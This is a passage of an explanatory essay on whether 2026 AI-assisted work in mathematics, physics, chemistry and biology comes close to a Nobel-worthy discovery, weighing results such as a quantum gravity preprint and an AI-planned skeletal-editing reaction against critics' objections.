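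Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it of gambling with people's lives, gave the most convincing denial that such predictions are marketing. He wrote that AI developers sincerely believe their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes him as saying, "This is not a marketing stunt." He added that executives often tone down their views in the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, confirmed that the belief is sincere. Clark also told his Oxford audience that slowing AI down would probably be good if the world could coordinate it, which makes a sales motive seem less likely.

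Coxon and Hubinger were discussing the danger of AI, not Nobel Prizes, but someone who expects superintelligence within a few years would expect great discoveries too. They can be sincere and still be wrong. People who already believed in rapid progress were more likely to join Anthropic, and they now work with colleagues who think the same.

Clark's interest as a company founder can make his forecast weak or even worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the forecast less likely to come true. Suppose a reader gives the forecast a 30% chance before hearing it from Clark. If a disinterested expert would make such a forecast 90% of the time when it was going to come true and 10% of the time when it wasn't, hearing it from that expert should raise the reader's estimate to 79%. If a company founder would make it 90% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second, the estimate should rise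 only to 39%. If the founder would make it regardless, the estimate should stay at 30%.

It does give a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on trusting Clark, especially as Anthropic sold its shares five months before his deadline. Sceptics can have interests too, and Haldane joked in Dubai about whether AI would make him redundant. OpenAI had plenty to gain from announcing the unit-distance proof, but outside mathematicians checked it, so the result doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI.

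## Have AI's results in mathematics and theoretical physics come close?

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. On 8 September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations for flowing liquids and gases. In the following weeks it published over 700 pages of solutions and partial progress on 372 problems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. On 26 October OpenAI added a proof, in every dimension, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to turn round. It also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a supposed limit on how fast a computer can solve certain problems.

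A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the zeros of a particular function, apart from some trivial ones, all lie on one line. Those zeros govern the spacing of the prime numbers. Mathematicians used Claude for the proof, as Peter Woit of Columbia University mentions in passing in *First Concrete Evidence for String Theory* (2026).

Some results were less original than they first looked. Scientific American reports that the key step in one proof by GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model that autumn, combined ideas in papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Still, generations of mathematicians had failed to solve several of these problems, and AI can clearly now do mathematics of the highest difficulty. But mathematics has no Nobel Prize,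 so these proofs count toward Clark's forecast only if they lead to a discovery in a field that has one.

### Proof and experiment

A proof in Lean shows that a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions someone typed in, but not that those were the right ones. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found a mismatch between the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes solution and the paper published with it. Hansen thought the code did contain a correct solution, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. Mathematicians can resolve such a mismatch by reading both texts carefully.

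In physics, researchers also have to find out whether nature behaves as the theory says, which they can't do by reading. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) uses general relativity as its example. Einstein's theory accounted for a drift in Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds a century without being adjusted to fit, but astronomers already knew about the drift, and physicists also wanted a prediction. The theory predicted that starlight passing near the Sun would bend by twice as much as a Newtonian estimate gives, and Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues checked this during an eclipse in 1919. Lean could have confirmed that the bending follows from Einstein's equations, but testing whether starlight actually bends that much required photographs of the stars.

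The Nobel statutes would allow expert scrutiny in place of an experiment, but in practice the academy usually waits for experimental or observational evidence. Peter Higgs and François Englert published their theory of how particles get mass in 1964 and won the prize in 2013, a year after physicists at the CERN laboratory found the particle it predicted. Stephen Hawking calculated in 1974 that black holes give off radiation. Most physicists accept his result, but nobody has detected the radiation, and he died in 2018 without a Nobel Prize.

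A theorist can avoid the long wait by explaining measurements that already exist. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained superconductivity in 1957, 46 years after its discovery, so experimenters immediately had plenty of data to compare with the theory. The three theorists won the Nobel Prize in 1972. Physics still has many unexplained measurements, and a team using AI could in principle explain one by Clark's deadline. Most of the main physics results of 2026 instead tidy up or extend existing theories.

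### Jammed spheres

Loose grains of sand slide past one another, but at a high enough density they lock together and behave like a solid. Physicists call this jamming, and it also happens in foams, powders and emulsions. Its theory is simplest for hard spheres in infinitely many dimensions. Near the jamming point, quantities such as the sizes of the gaps between spheres and the strengths of the weakest contacts follow power laws, whose exponents are called critical exponents.

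Numerical work had shown to high precision that two of the exponents, a and b, satisfy a + b = 1, but nobody could prove it. The relation matters because it links two separate accounts of jamming. One comes from the statistics of glasses and describes the enormous number of states in which the spheres can get stuck. The other is mechanical and concerns whether the contacts can only just hold the packing in place.

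In July 2026 Giorgio Parisi, who shared the 2021 physics prize, and Francesco Zamponi released a proof. Spider's Web's *Noblista użył Claude’a do fizyki. Tak powstał nowy dowód* reports that it came from a 40-prompt conversation with Claude Opus 4.7. The physicists first asked for numerical work, and the model wrote a C++ program to test the relation precisely. They asked for a proof only towards the end. The model derived it largely by itself, then corrected inaccuracies that the physicists found in the first version. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, later helped with minor steps. Parisi and Zamponi checked the argument, cut passages they found unclear and released the proof under their own names.

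Here an AI clearly supplied the decisive argument, in a team with a Nobel laureate. But the proof takes several things from earlier theory, including the existence of the kind of solution it describes, and it confirms something specialists already believed. By contrast, Kenneth Wilson won the 1982 physics prize for a theory of critical exponents that explained why very different materials share the same ones, a pattern experimenters had measured but could not account for. Parisi's own prize, an even closer comparison, honoured a method from around 1980 for describing disordered systems, which spread from magnets to biology and machine learning over the next 40 years. Proving one relation inside that framework is useful, but it is well short of either achievement.

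### Nine loops

In September, Claude met Matt von Hippel's challenge with a much longer calculation. To predict what happens when particles collide, physicists start with a rough answer and add corrections, which they count in loops. Each extra loop makes the answer more precise and the calculation far harder. Most calculations stop at two or three loops, and the most precise predictions in particle physics use five.

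Physicists can go further in planar N=4 super Yang–Mills, a simplified and much more symmetric relative of the theory of the strong force. In 2023, Lance Dixon of the SLAC laboratory in California and his colleagues reached eight loops for six particles. Von Hippel asked for the ninth loop, at a price an ordinary academic could afford.

According to ITHome, physicists at Anthropic gave the problem to Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Science, the company's research system. The prompt simply stated what to calculate. One researcher added that they were going to bed, and that Claude should report every four to six hours and continue unless told to stop. Within days, Claude had obtained the result in two ways.

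One route was a bootstrap, which ITHome compares to a sudoku. Claude started with all the functions that could appear in the answer and used physical rules to eliminate the wrong ones until a single combination remained. The other route went through a simpler quantity, a form factor, which a symmetry called antipodal duality translates into the six-particle answer. With the old method, this calculation had 1.85 million unknowns, too many to fit in the computer's memory. Claude used the duality to guess part of the answer, which, together with other symmetries, cut the number of unknowns to 76,000. It worked in whole numbers to avoid rounding errors and repeated the calculation with several large primes as a check. The result has more than 30 billion terms on one slice alone, compared with 1.67 billion at eight loops.

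Each route cost between $1,000 and $2,000, nearly all of it for running Claude. The Python calculations for the bootstrap used 96 processors for a week and cost about $100.

Dixon received the answer on 1 September and confirmed it after two weeks of checking. His group had been stuck on nine loops since finishing eight. But Claude relied on methods that Dixon and his collaborators had developed, and von Hippel wrote on his blog, 4gravitons, that the problem had a "clear recipe" and was much easier than a Millennium problem. On 17 September Song He's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences posted the core of the same result. They had built the framework themselves and used GPT-6 for some of the constraints, so physicists would have had most of the answer that month without Claude. The gluon formula is a better example of a team that may have needed its model, since Strominger told the Harvard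 Gazette that the physicists might have found the trick the next day or never.

No experiment can test the nine-loop result, because the simplified theory does not describe real particles. Even for theories that do, the Nobel Prize has gone to the method rather than the longest calculation. Sin-Itiro Tomonaga, Julian Schwinger and Richard Feynman won in 1965 for showing how to calculate corrections to the behaviour of electrons and light that matched measurements. Toichiro Kinoshita spent decades extending one such calculation to five loops, and its agreement with experiment is among the best in science, but he died in 2023 without a Nobel Prize. Dixon similarly called it a great achievement that language models can follow the complicated recipes people set them, but he expects a deeper shock when they propose new physical principles before people do.

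### Left-handed particles on a grid

In October Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist, used GPT-6 Astra on a problem that physicists have struggled with for about 50 years. Physicists can define the theory of a force precisely, without relying on a series of corrections, by replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points and then making the grid finer. This works well for electromagnetism and the strong force. It is much harder for the weak force, because that force acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles, and the grid tends not to preserve the difference.

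Craig's preprint lists nearly 60 earlier proposals. He chose one by Martin Lüscher, who had solved a simpler case in 1998, and suggested a way to extend it to the forces of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of known particles. After several rounds of work with Astra and outside experts, he arrived at a proof, with Astra leading the work on it. Astra also suggested another way to handle quantities that come out infinite, according to Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟*. Craig wrote parts of the 123-page paper himself and heavily rewrote the parts Astra wrote. He and his colleagues proposed the tests, including a check in Lean, and Astra carried them out.

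Astra ran its own Lean check, but this matters little because Lean accepts or rejects a step regardless of who submits it. People have to judge how important the result is, and many of those best placed to do so now have a connection to OpenAI. Woit's *OpenAI Conference at KITP* (2026) reports that Craig, Strominger and three other well-known theorists were visiting scientists at OpenAI when they helped to organise an October conference on AI and physics.

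A mathematical result of this general kind has won the physics prize. In 1971 Gerard 't Hooft, then a student of Martinus Veltman, showed that theories like the one combining electromagnetism with the weak force give finite, usable answers. The two shared the 1999 prize, after accelerators had confirmed many predictions that their work made possible. To be fairly compared with 't Hooft's, Craig's result would still need to provide both a complete definition once the grid becomes infinitely fine and a practical way of calculating something that an accelerator could measure.

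### A theory that physicists already trusted

OpenAI's announcement of 26 October also covered physics. In 1954, Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed a kind of theory that turned out to describe every fundamental force except gravity, as von Hippel explains in 4gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists*. Physicists are happy with it, but mathematicians want proof that it is well defined. Solving one of the Millennium problems requires that proof, along with a proof that the theory has a mass gap, which means that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

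By 9 September, OpenAI's models had written a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists, and by 18 September they had written one for the full theory of the strong force. The company finished the Lean version of the first proof on 16 October. Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) quotes these dates from the announcement. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page manuscript to a group led by David Gross, a 2004 physics laureate, and the group published it only about a month later, after other scientists had objected to the secrecy.

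The Lean code shows that the models proved the statements in the code, but Woit disputes how much those statements establish. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), he points out that the official description of the Millennium problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes proofs that obtain the theory as a limit without establishing its properties. He argues that OpenAI's proof is of that kind and does not include the mass gap. Jaffe was a member of Gross's group, so he was in a good position to judge.

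The same release contained what OpenAI described as a unified completion of the Standard Model, based on a symmetry called SU(5). Woit objected that it has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs, and that experiments ruled out SU(5) theories long ago. The simplest of them, from 1974, predicted that protons decay, but physicists monitored huge tanks of water for years without seeing decay at the predicted rate. Such a theory would still be wrong about our universe even if a computer verified all of its mathematics.

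Yang–Mills theory presents almost the opposite difficulty, because experiments have confirmed it for decades. Gross shared his prize for a 1973 calculation showing that the strong force gets weaker at very short distances, which explained puzzling results from accelerators. A proof that the theory exists mathematically would not change any prediction, so it would be a great result for mathematicians but would be unlikely to win the physics prize.

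### Fifty unpublished problems

These successes are hand-picked, since companies and physicists rarely announce problems that a model failed to solve. Suvrat Raju, a theorist in Bengaluru, and a colleague built a fairer test. They asked other physicists for small research findings that had never appeared online, so that no model could have memorised the answers (Kagan-Kans, 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*). Each finding would take a leading specialist about a day to work out.

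In September the best models solved about 60% of the problems in a preliminary version of the test. By the time the test was complete, GPT-6 Astra was solving nearly 90%. Sky News Arabia gives a final score of 49 out of 50. Part of the last rise may come from corrections to the experts' answers. In some cases where Astra disagreed with those answers, the researchers rechecked their work and found small mistakes.

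A score like that makes it hard to attribute the successes with gluons or jammed spheres to luck. A team looking for a major discovery can now get a day's worth of expert calculation on request and usually trust it. But the physicists who contributed to the test had already chosen the questions and knew they had answers, and they had considered the findings too minor to publish. Raju thinks current models still lack scientific taste, the ability to choose a question worth pursuing. The test also involved no experiments.

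Another researcher asked ChatGPT and Claude for ideas in high-energy physics, then had them choose a topic and write a draft paper together. The models finished within hours, but people needed weeks to check the calculations. At that rate, a single model could produce enough drafts to keep a physics department busy checking them for a year.

### A quantum theory of gravity?

The year's most ambitious physics claim raises all of these problems. On 25 November, *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposed a quantum theory of gravity for empty space. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran lists Stanford University as his affiliation and also works for OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, shared the preprint.

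General relativity treats gravity as the curvature of spacetime, while quantum mechanics describes matter and the other forces. The obvious way to combine them is to assume a fixed spacetime and treat small ripples in it as particles called gravitons. This works at low energies, but more precise calculations produce infinities that physicists cannot remove by adjusting a limited number of constants. String theory and loop quantum gravity are the best-known attempts to solve this problem, but experiments have not confirmed either.

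Chandrasekaran does not assume a fixed spacetime. He considers a causal diamond, the region between the light spreading out from one event and the light converging on a later one. Its boundary consists of two cones of light that meet at a corner.

Einstein's equations limit what the gravitational field can look like on that boundary. Chandrasekaran solves these constraints in the ordinary, non-quantum theory, which leaves him with a set of quantities that can vary independently. He then turns them into quantum ones with a standard recipe, canonical quantisation. In the simplest case, a position q and its momentum p become operators for which the order of multiplication matters:

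qp − pq = iħ

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π.

He also needs a clock, because a theory in which spacetime fluctuates has no outside time. He follows a ray of light from near the diamond's first tip to the corner, and the clock's reading is how far along the ray the corner lies. Gravitational waves change this reading, so limiting it also limits how much gravitational radiation the diamond can contain. To describe larger regions, he joins diamonds together by matching the fields on their shared boundary and adding up the contributions of all possible states there.

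The main claim is that these sums always give finite answers. As a test, Chandrasekaran calculates the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons. His result is finite, but it becomes infinite if he first expands it in powers of G, the strength of gravity, as physicists usually do. A much simpler integral, which does not come from the preprint, shows how this can happen:

∫₁^∞ dk / (k(1 + Gk)) = ln(1 + 1/G)

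The right-hand side is finite for any G above zero, but if you expand in G before integrating, the first term is ∫₁^∞ dk/k, which is infinite. The infinity comes from the approximation, not from the quantity itself. Physicists have long hoped that the infinities of quantum gravity are of this kind.

Chandrasekaran derives several further results. A diamond of limited size has only a finite number of independent states, so areas come in steps rather than varying smoothly. The entropy of a black hole equals a quarter of its surface area in Planck units, as Jacob Bekenstein and Hawking found in the 1970s, with a small logarithmic correction that agrees with an earlier calculation by Ashoke Sen. At large scales, the theory reproduces Einstein's equations with the first quantum correction.

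Agreement with Bekenstein, Hawking and Sen is reassuring, but their results are also theoretical, and nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, the main term in the entropy is about 10⁷⁷ and the logarithmic correction is only in the hundreds, so no realistic measurement could detect the correction.

#### What GPT-6 Astra did

Chandrasekaran credits the model with several months of intensive collaboration on the calculations and proofs, which used about 400 million tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI supplied the computing power. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that, at an OpenAI event in October, he described how he works on a different project. He said he chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges whether the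 answers matter, while AI agents work out the calculations, try alternatives and revise the arguments.

That easily fits a fair reading of Clark's "team of humans and an AI system", and the date falls within his one-year forecast. The remaining question is whether the theory is right.

#### The objections

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, calls Chandrasekaran a serious physicist but writes in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026) that the preprint "doesn't even come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity". He mainly objects to canonical quantisation, which he says works backwards by starting from the classical theory and hoping that a sensible quantum one comes out. If the classical theory contains the product qp, for example, it doesn't determine whether the quantum version should contain qp or pq, and different choices can lead to different theories.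 There is also no guarantee that the resulting theory reduces to general relativity at large scales. Attempts to quantise gravity this way stalled in the 1980s, and in Oppenheim's view the preprint solves none of the big problems from that time.

*ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026), a Russian article, gives more detailed objections from an unnamed critic, almost certainly Oppenheim. The preprint takes as an axiom the requirement that a theory of gravity not depend on the coordinates physicists choose, but it does not prove that any consistent theory satisfies all its axioms. The argument for a finite number of states assumes that a certain sum over those states is finite, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The check on the large-scale limit needs an operator that governs how the system changes in time, and the critic says the preprint does not construct this operator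 in the required form.

The objection about the finite number of states is the most serious if it holds, because the steps in area and much of the interest of the entropy calculation depend on that number being finite. Chandrasekaran partly concedes the point. According to Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica*, a footnote describes one step in the argument for states inside the diamond as heuristic, meaning plausible but unproven.

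Oppenheim also had Claude agents compare the preprint with the known problems of its approach. They listed 21 problems and judged that the preprint solved one minor one, sidestepped seven, relied on assumptions to get past six and did not address the other seven. He had not checked every detail of their work, so the tally deserves less weight than the objections he endorsed himself. He also has a rival theory to defend, in which spacetime stays classical, but other specialists can check his arguments. Campos Ortiz (2026) reports in *Jonathan Oppenheim, experto en gravedad cuántica, advierte sobre el supuesto avance* that he was calling the claim false by 6 December.

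Woit was harsher and less specific. Replying to a reader under his post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026), he called the preprint "worthless slop". When another reader objected that it seemed clearly written and explained its ideas well, Woit replied that he had seen thousands of similar claims about quantum gravity come to nothing, and that this one differed only in being the work of a machine, paid for by a company with a record of misleading claims about physics. That is a good reason to expect the theory to fail, but it does not identify a mistake. His point about checking was stronger. If a long, unreadable paper has a Lean proof of an important theorem, mathematicians know it contains something of value. Physicists have no such signal, so he would rather wait for a short paper that explains a new idea.

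Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* says Woit called the preprint a publicity stunt as well, although he had used those words about OpenAI's Yang–Mills release. The article also quotes the astrophysicist Hontas Farmer, who found no testable hypotheses in the preprint and considerable overlap with existing work.

The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was more favourable. He was struck by how much the preprint contains, and thought it would have taken years before AI instead of presumably a few months. He worried that access to tokens could become a new source of inequality in science. Without the AI, he suggested, the same paper would have caused less excitement and less ferocious criticism. He called it an interesting project, leaving open whether the theory works, and proposed waiting to see where the next 400 million tokens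 lead.

Chandrasekaran anticipated at least one objection in the preprint. He cuts off the tips of each diamond, which might seem to discard the tiny distances at which quantum gravity matters. He answers that another diamond can cover the missing piece, so its contribution returns when he joins the regions together. In October he had also said that work outside formally checkable mathematics needs human judgement on whether a result is legitimate, which is more or less what Oppenheim and Woit were asking for.

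Journal review may not provide that judgement reliably. In 2025 Steve Hsu published a paper in Physics Letters B whose main idea he credited to GPT-5, and Brockman promoted that paper too. Oppenheim's *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025) argues that the paper addressed a question physicists had answered 35 years earlier, and got the answer wrong.

#### Could it win without a test?

If Chandrasekaran were right, hardly anyone would question the discovery's importance, but the academy would still need a reason to believe it. The preprint does not yet predict anything that an experiment could measure, and it leaves out matter entirely. Quantum effects of gravity should become strong at around 10⁻³⁵ metres, roughly 15 powers of ten below what the largest particle accelerator can probe. String theorists have had the same problem for half a century, and none has won a Nobel Prize for string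 theory.

Penrose's prize is the most encouraging precedent, because it rewarded a mathematical proof. But his proof concerned general relativity, which had passed every test for a century, and he shared the prize with two astronomers, Reinhard Genzel and Andrea Ghez, whose measurements of stars had revealed a huge, compact object at the centre of the Milky Way. Chandrasekaran would first have to show that his theory is consistent, then extend it to matter, and then find something for astronomers or experimenters to look for.

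Clark's deadline applies only to the discovery, so he would still be right if the discovery were confirmed in 2060 and then won the prize. Given the objections so far, the forecast is very unlikely to come true that way.

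## Have laboratory discoveries made with AI come close?

By early December 2026, AI systems had helped scientists make new materials, improve chemical reactions and design drugs that appear to work in patients, but none of these results looks like a Nobel Prize-winning discovery. Most improve something that already existed, or more quickly reach a goal scientists had already set. The result most likely to change its field is a lung drug aimed at a protein that an AI system picked out. But that project began years before Clark's lecture, and its decisive trial will finish after his deadline.

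The people who propose a laboratory result can often test it within weeks, which gives it an advantage over a theory of quantum gravity.

### Yaghi's crystals

Omar Yaghi won his share of the 2025 chemistry prize for crystals that are full of tiny holes and can soak up gases or water. One kind, the metal-organic framework (MOF), joins metal atoms with carbon-based molecules. Another, the covalent organic framework (COF), usually contains no metal, and strong covalent bonds join its building blocks. These bonds make COFs tough but hard to crystallise, because the blocks tend to lock into a tangle before they can form a regular pattern. Chemists usually have to try many mixtures of solvent and catalyst to find one that works.

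At the Lindau meeting in July 2026, Yaghi described his experience with ChatGPT. According to Grove, Yaghi's group gave the model a page and a half about the chemistry and the accuracy checks they needed. Most of its suggestions were obvious, but the chemists would never have thought of a few of them. Within three cycles of experiments, they had a product more crystalline than anything reported before, which Yaghi called "progress in two weeks, not 10 years."

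Yaghi did not name the crystal, but one published experiment fits his account. The review *AI agents for MOFs and COFs discovery* (2026) describes how a system called LFAST helped chemists make a new material, COF-2000. They tested 96 mixtures of solvents and catalysts at a time, scored each product for crystallinity, and compared the X-ray patterns of the best products with the pattern calculated for the crystal. They ran four batches, which would match Yaghi's three cycles if he did not count the first. In that case, his two weeks of progress involved 384 tests.

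Yaghi said that developing such a crystal by older methods takes three to ten years. Nobody ran the older method alongside the new one, so the size of the gain is his estimate. Some of the gain may come from the robots his laboratory now uses. An earlier system from his group combined seven ChatGPT-style assistants with Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method for choosing the next experiment. Yaghi, Zheng and colleagues used it to find better conditions for making two MOFs and a COF in a microwave.

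In *Synthesis of covalent organic frameworks for photocatalytic hydrogen peroxide production* (2026), another group describes a crystal designed this way that uses light to make hydrogen peroxide, a common disinfectant and bleach. Language models guided the choice of the crystal's building blocks and of the chemical link between them. The hydrogen peroxide solution reached about 0.28% by weight, roughly a tenth of the strength sold in pharmacies, and the process stored 1.39% of the incoming solar energy.

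These materials are new, but they belong to a family that chemists have been extending for two decades. Yaghi's own prize rewarded work that opened up a field like this one. To compare with that work, a more crystalline COF would need to do something no existing material can, such as capture carbon dioxide cheaply enough for large-scale use.

### Materials that may not have been new

Chemists have reason to be careful with claims about new materials. In 2023 a robotic laboratory at Berkeley tried, with little human help, to make dozens of compounds that a computer had predicted. Its creators first reported that it had made 41 of 58 compounds, while ITHome gives the figures as 36 of 57.

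The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues examined the products and concluded that none was a new material. The predictions had assumed that every element in a crystal has its own fixed positions. In real crystals, similar elements often share positions at random, and the result can be a known compound. The laboratory identified its products automatically from X-ray patterns, and software can easily confuse the two arrangements. The project's leader, Gerbrand Ceder, defended it as a demonstration of what an automated laboratory could do. That may be fair, but making a known compound automatically is a much smaller achievement than discovering a new one.

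Google DeepMind had a similar problem on a larger scale with the 2.2 million predicted crystals it published the same year, of which it considered about 380,000 the most stable. The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri looked at a selection and found very few that were new, believable and useful. A predicted crystal is a hypothesis until somebody makes it, and most of these would have no obvious purpose even if they existed.

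### A better way to join two molecules

The Polish company Molecule.one built a laboratory for AI models to use. Its Maria platform turns a research idea into instructions for robots that mix tiny amounts of chemicals, then analyses the results. In 2026 the company connected Maria to two frontier models, one after the other.

The first project, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, concerned Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that uses copper to join a carbon atom to a nitrogen atom. Many medicines contain a carbon–nitrogen bond. The reaction has a low yield, meaning that little of the starting material becomes the desired product, when the nitrogen belongs to a primary sulfonamide, a chemical group related to those in many antibiotics and cancer drugs.

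OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes how scientists asked the system to improve one of several important kinds of reaction. GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of proposals. Chemists read the top few and chose four to test. One focused on primary sulfonamides, which the model had picked out as a problem worth solving, and suggested adding a mild oxidant such as TEMPO. The idea surprised the chemists. According to R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*, it works partly by suppressing a side reaction that destroys one of the ingredients before it can form the desired bond.

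The robots ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds, which would take a chemist doing three a day more than nine years. The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions yielding more than 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. After the first round, the system proposed follow-up tests, which showed that a much cheaper compound related to TEMPO works almost as well.

Human chemists then repeated the reaction by hand with 14 pairs of ingredients in larger quantities. TEMPO raised the yield for 11 of them and more than doubled it for eight. If TEMPO had no effect and each yield was equally likely to rise or fall, at least 11 would rise only about 3% of the time. Together with the robot data, this is good evidence that the effect is real. But these chemists were part of the project, and no independent laboratory had reproduced the result when OpenAI announced it. Of the other three proposals,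 experiments supported two and disproved one.

Molecule.one searched the standard chemical databases, and four outside chemists agreed that the finding was new enough to publish. Piotr Byrski, the company's chief executive, more modestly called TEMPO "underexplored" in this reaction. The reaction still wastes most of the starting material, with an average yield of 25%. The 2010 chemistry prize went to Richard Heck, Ei-ichi Negishi and Akira Suzuki for using palladium to join carbon atoms, which gave chemists a general way to build complicated molecules. Adding TEMPO makes one existing reaction more useful for one class of ingredients, which could help medicinal chemists without changing how they work.

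### Thirty-one days in October

The second project gave the AI more control over the research question. Google DeepMind and Molecule.one connected Maria to Gemini 4 Argon on 2 October and asked the system to propose a new line of research. They gave it a few hints, such as to look for valuable reagents that could make new reactions possible. All the steps also had to take place in one container, which saves money.

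Within three days the system had produced an idea and a detailed plan. The idea was to connect two common building blocks and remove a nitrogen atom, leaving a direct bond between two carbon atoms. Chemists call this kind of precise change to a molecule's core skeletal editing, and the team describes it in its preprint as the holy grail of organic chemistry. Many drugs contain the type of structure that the proposed change would produce.

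On 12 October Maria took half an hour to plan 384 experiments, which chemists then adjusted. The robots started two days later, and the first round largely failed. It produced some promising intermediate products, but they kept their nitrogen. The chemists examined them and found that two ingredients used in nearly all the experiments reacted badly with each other, which neither they nor the AI had predicted. One of the AI's experiments that avoided the combination worked.

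The chemists did some checks by hand and asked the system to plan another round with a replacement for the troublesome ingredient. This time 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In the last automated round, six of seven reactions gave the right product in a single container, as UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* also reports. Seven attempts are too few to estimate the success rate reliably, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to almost 100%. The range of products is more convincing. According to Inc. Russia, the team made 52 compounds, 39 of which do not appear in two large commercial catalogues. The method also uses a reagent that costs less than a tenth as much as the specialised alternative.

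By 1 November the team had shown that the reaction works with many starting compounds. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* describes the project as taking 31 days from conception to validation. The team announced the reaction on 30 November, so other laboratories have had little time to try it, and nobody has yet tested whether it is practical in industry.

This is one of the best examples so far of a model choosing a worthwhile question and helping to answer it in the laboratory. In the mathematics and physics examples, people had mostly chosen the questions. But the system misread some of the papers it cited, and it might not have recovered from the first round without chemists who could work out what had gone wrong. The result easily fits Clark's description of a "team of humans and an AI system", and it falls within the period of his forecast.

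The chemistry is less new. Mark Levin's group at the University of Chicago had already published a general way to delete nitrogen atoms from a large class of molecules in 2021. Gemini and Maria made a related edit cheaper and combined it with the steps before it. The fairest comparison is with the work of Benjamin List and David MacMillan, who showed in 2000 that small organic molecules can speed up reactions and control which mirror-image form of the product results. Other chemists used that principle to invent hundreds of reactions, and List and MacMillan won the 2021 chemistry prize. So far the October method is one useful reaction, but it could become more important if chemists use it to invent others.

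### Ideas about living cells

Biologists have tested AI hypotheses too, though the tests are harder to interpret. Google's Co-Scientist, launched in February 2025, is a group of Gemini-based agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses in a tournament. *Google AI ‘co-scientist’ can reduce early hypothesis generation from weeks to days* (Buntz, 2025) describes Co-Scientist's first three tests. In two of them, it suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia and found possible drug targets for liver scarring. Laboratory experiments supported suggestions in both cases.

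In the third test, Co-Scientist took two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Researchers had reached the same explanation after about ten years of work but had not yet published it. The comparison favors the AI, because the ten years included experiments, and by the end of that time the researchers knew which question to ask. New Scientist later reported that the same researchers had published an important part of the answer in 2023, in a paper the system had been given. It also quoted a specialist who said the drugs in the liver study were already well known to reduce scarring.

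Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) reports that Google has since tried the system on other problems, including plant immunity, and that the main paper appeared in Nature in 2026. Publication there shows that reviewers took the method seriously, but it does not make the hypotheses more important, and finding another use for an existing drug rarely changes a field.

FutureHouse's system Robin, also from 2025, came closer to a complete cycle of research. It looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear debris. People ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the results and used those to suggest further drugs. One of these, ripasudil, increased the clearing of debris in cultured cells. Doctors in Japan already prescribed ripasudil for glaucoma, so a clinical trial could start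 sooner than with a new drug. But many treatments that work on cells in a dish fail in patients.

At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, a system that studies yeast, as the robot scientist Adam did, now runs most of the instruments itself. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments* explains that the researchers gave it about 60,000 known relationships between yeast's genes, chemistry and behaviour. A program searched these for logical rules, so people can read the reasoning. The rules and new measurements of the cells' chemistry led to 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. A language model then designed experiments that the equipment could carry out, and robots grew the yeast and took samples.

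The researchers selected hypotheses about five of the amino acids and tested them on yeast under different kinds of chemical stress. Aminoadipate partly protected the cells from formic acid, and arginine made caffeine slow their growth more. These interactions were largely unexplored, but they are small facts about an organism that biologists know extremely well. The system tested only a fraction of the hypotheses on its list, and it is valuable because it can keep producing and checking such facts.

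### Drugs that have reached patients

In *Import AI 477* (October 2026), Clark cited drugs designed largely by AI as a sign of progress. The most important is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which the lungs gradually fill with scar tissue. Existing drugs can slow the damage but not reverse it.

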